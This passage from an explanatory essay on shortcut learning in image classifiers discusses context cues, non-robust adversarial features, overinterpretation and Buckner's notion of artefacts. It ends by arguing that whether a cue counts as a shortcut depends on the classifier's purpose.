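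Two datasets could be identical down to the last pixel even if one was made by pasting dogs into pictures of bamboo forests and the other by photographing bamboo forests in a country where dogs live in all of them. A network trained on either dataset, with the same starting weights and the same order of pictures, would end up the same. Yet the dog is a shortcut in the first case and arguably a fair clue in the second. The datasets differ only in how the pictures were made, so examining the network can't reveal whether the dog is a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about their stars and moons when they note that a network can't infer from the training data which rule the designer intended.

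Ordinary photographs can be just as ambiguous. In their later paper on Places, Zhou and colleagues describe a picture of people camping in a junkyard. The correct label was "junkyard", but their network predicted "campsite". If the network relied on tents, it used a genuine feature of campsites, and its prediction counted as wrong mainly because each picture has only one label.

### Context in object recognition

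Context can be useful for recognising objects and still cause errors. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Don’t Judge an Object by Its Context*, studied objects that usually appear with a companion. In the training pictures of COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday photographs, 2,209 pictures show skis with a person and only 29 show skis without one. The researchers trained a network to list everything in a picture and measured how much its output for an object b depended on a companion c:

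bias(b, c) = average output for b with c present / average output for b with c absent

Both averages cover only pictures that contain b. For the 20 objects with the strongest dependence on a companion, the network's mean average precision was 66.2 percent when the companion was present and 24.5 percent when it was absent. This score measures how well the network ranked pictures with the object above pictures without it.

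This gap probably overstates how much the network depended on context, because average precision tends to be lower for things that are rare in the test set, and skis on their own are rare. Singh and colleagues also note that skateboards without riders appear from more varied viewpoints, which would make them harder to recognise anyway.

Singh and colleagues wanted to keep some context, because it helps when an object is partly hidden or unclear. When they discarded the training pictures that showed both object and companion, the score on pictures without the companion rose to 28.4 percent, but the score on pictures with it fell from 66.2 to 28.7 percent. Their preferred method splits the network's final features into two halves and trains only one half on pictures without the companion. It scored 28.8 percent without the companion and 66.0 percent with it.

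By their standard, a network may use the skier to help recognise the skis, provided it can also recognise skis lying in the snow. A designer could likewise let a scene network use the bed to help recognise a bedroom, provided it can still recognise the bedroom when the bed is out of the frame.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, challenge the assumption that a genuine feature has to make sense to people. They studied adversarial examples, pictures altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, written y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class:

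E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it remains useful after the most damaging small change δ that the definition allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Ordinary training rewards features only for how well they predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues note that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

Researchers altered the CIFAR10 training pictures to show that ordinary photographs contain useful features that aren't robust. They changed each picture slightly until a trained network assigned it to a different class, then labeled it as that class. Every dog might be labeled "cat", for instance, while still looking like a dog. A new network trained on these pictures classified 43.7 percent of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent after normal training. The visible content of the training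 pictures would have taught it the wrong classes, so it must have learned from the changes that people can't see. When the researchers chose the new classes at random, accuracy was 63.3 percent.

This is strong evidence that patterns invisible to people help to predict the classes of real photographs. As Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that every adversarial example uses such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the exceptions "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the patterns are small parts of familiar features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a higher standard for real features, arguing that if these patterns were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able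 to learn good general representations from them alone.

Ilyas and colleagues' view implies that the pasted dog and the date stamp are features like any others, and that people who want a network to ignore them have to build that preference into its training. The example of the two identical datasets is consistent with this view, because nothing in the pictures indicates that a network should use the bamboo rather than the dog.

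In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that networks made confident decisions from fragments of unaltered pixels that mean nothing to people. They masked each CIFAR10 picture one pixel at a time, each time removing the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, until 5 percent of the pixels remained. A ResNet18 classified 94.8 percent of these fragments correctly, compared with 95.2 percent of whole pictures. Four people classified 19.2 percent of the fragments correctly. On ImageNet, the pixels that were enough for a confident answer often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo.

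New networks trained only on the fragments did almost as well on fragments of test pictures, and Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. Their procedure may explain part of this result. The first network's confidence determined which pixels stayed, so the choice of pixels can itself reveal that network's answer to the new networks. Another ResNet18, trained on whole pictures, classified only 25.8 percent of the first one's fragments correctly, which suggests that it didn't use the same patterns. The fragments also show only what is enough for a confident answer, and with the whole picture available, the network may use the pizza as well as the plate.

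### Artefacts

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) argues that a predictive pattern can be an artefact of how information was recorded or processed, rather than noise or a real feature of what the picture shows. A lens flare, for example, indicates where the light in a scene came from, but the scene contains nothing flare-shaped. While living in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when cycling through one forest, where sunlight flickered through the trees, so the jagged pattern in his vision perfectly predicted that forest even though it wasn't part of it.

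The pasted dog and the date stamp fit this description well, since they predict the label only because of how someone made the dataset. But Buckner warns against dismissing a pattern just because people can't see it. Some birds see colour contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people, and those contrasts are real properties of the feathers.

Buckner proposes checking whether different kinds of network find the same pattern, because an artefact of one design should be absent from the others. This wouldn't expose a planted cue, because the cue is in the data and available to every design. He also proposes changing the pattern to see whether anything else changes. Removing the bed from a bedroom changes what people can do there, but curing the migraine wouldn't change the forest, and removing the dog wouldn't change the bamboo.

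Even so, Buckner accepts that the same pattern can be an artefact for one purpose and not for another. For example, the director J. J. Abrams wanted the many lens flares in his *Star Trek* film, so they are part of the picture there rather than artefacts.

### What a measurement can settle

An experimenter can measure how much a network relies on the bed or the dog without deciding whether the cue is legitimate. To measure failure, they also have to decide the correct answer for the edited picture. A bamboo forest without its dog is still a bamboo forest, but a bedroom without its bed could be a bedroom or just an empty room.

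Suppose an experimenter removes the beds from 100 bedroom pictures, and the network changes its answer to "empty room" for 40 and keeps "bedroom" for the rest. The network has made 40 errors if the correct label is still "bedroom", or 60 if it is now "empty room". The measured reliance on beds is the same either way, and no further experiment on the network can establish which count is right.

Whether beds count as a shortcut or a genuine feature of bedrooms depends on what the classifier is for. A company that sorts holiday photographs of furnished flats can let its network rely heavily on beds, because nearly every bedroom it receives will have one. An estate agent who also sells empty houses needs to decide which empty rooms count as bedrooms, then measure how much accuracy the network loses without beds. In a hospital, where most wards are full of beds, the same network might label many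 wards as bedrooms.
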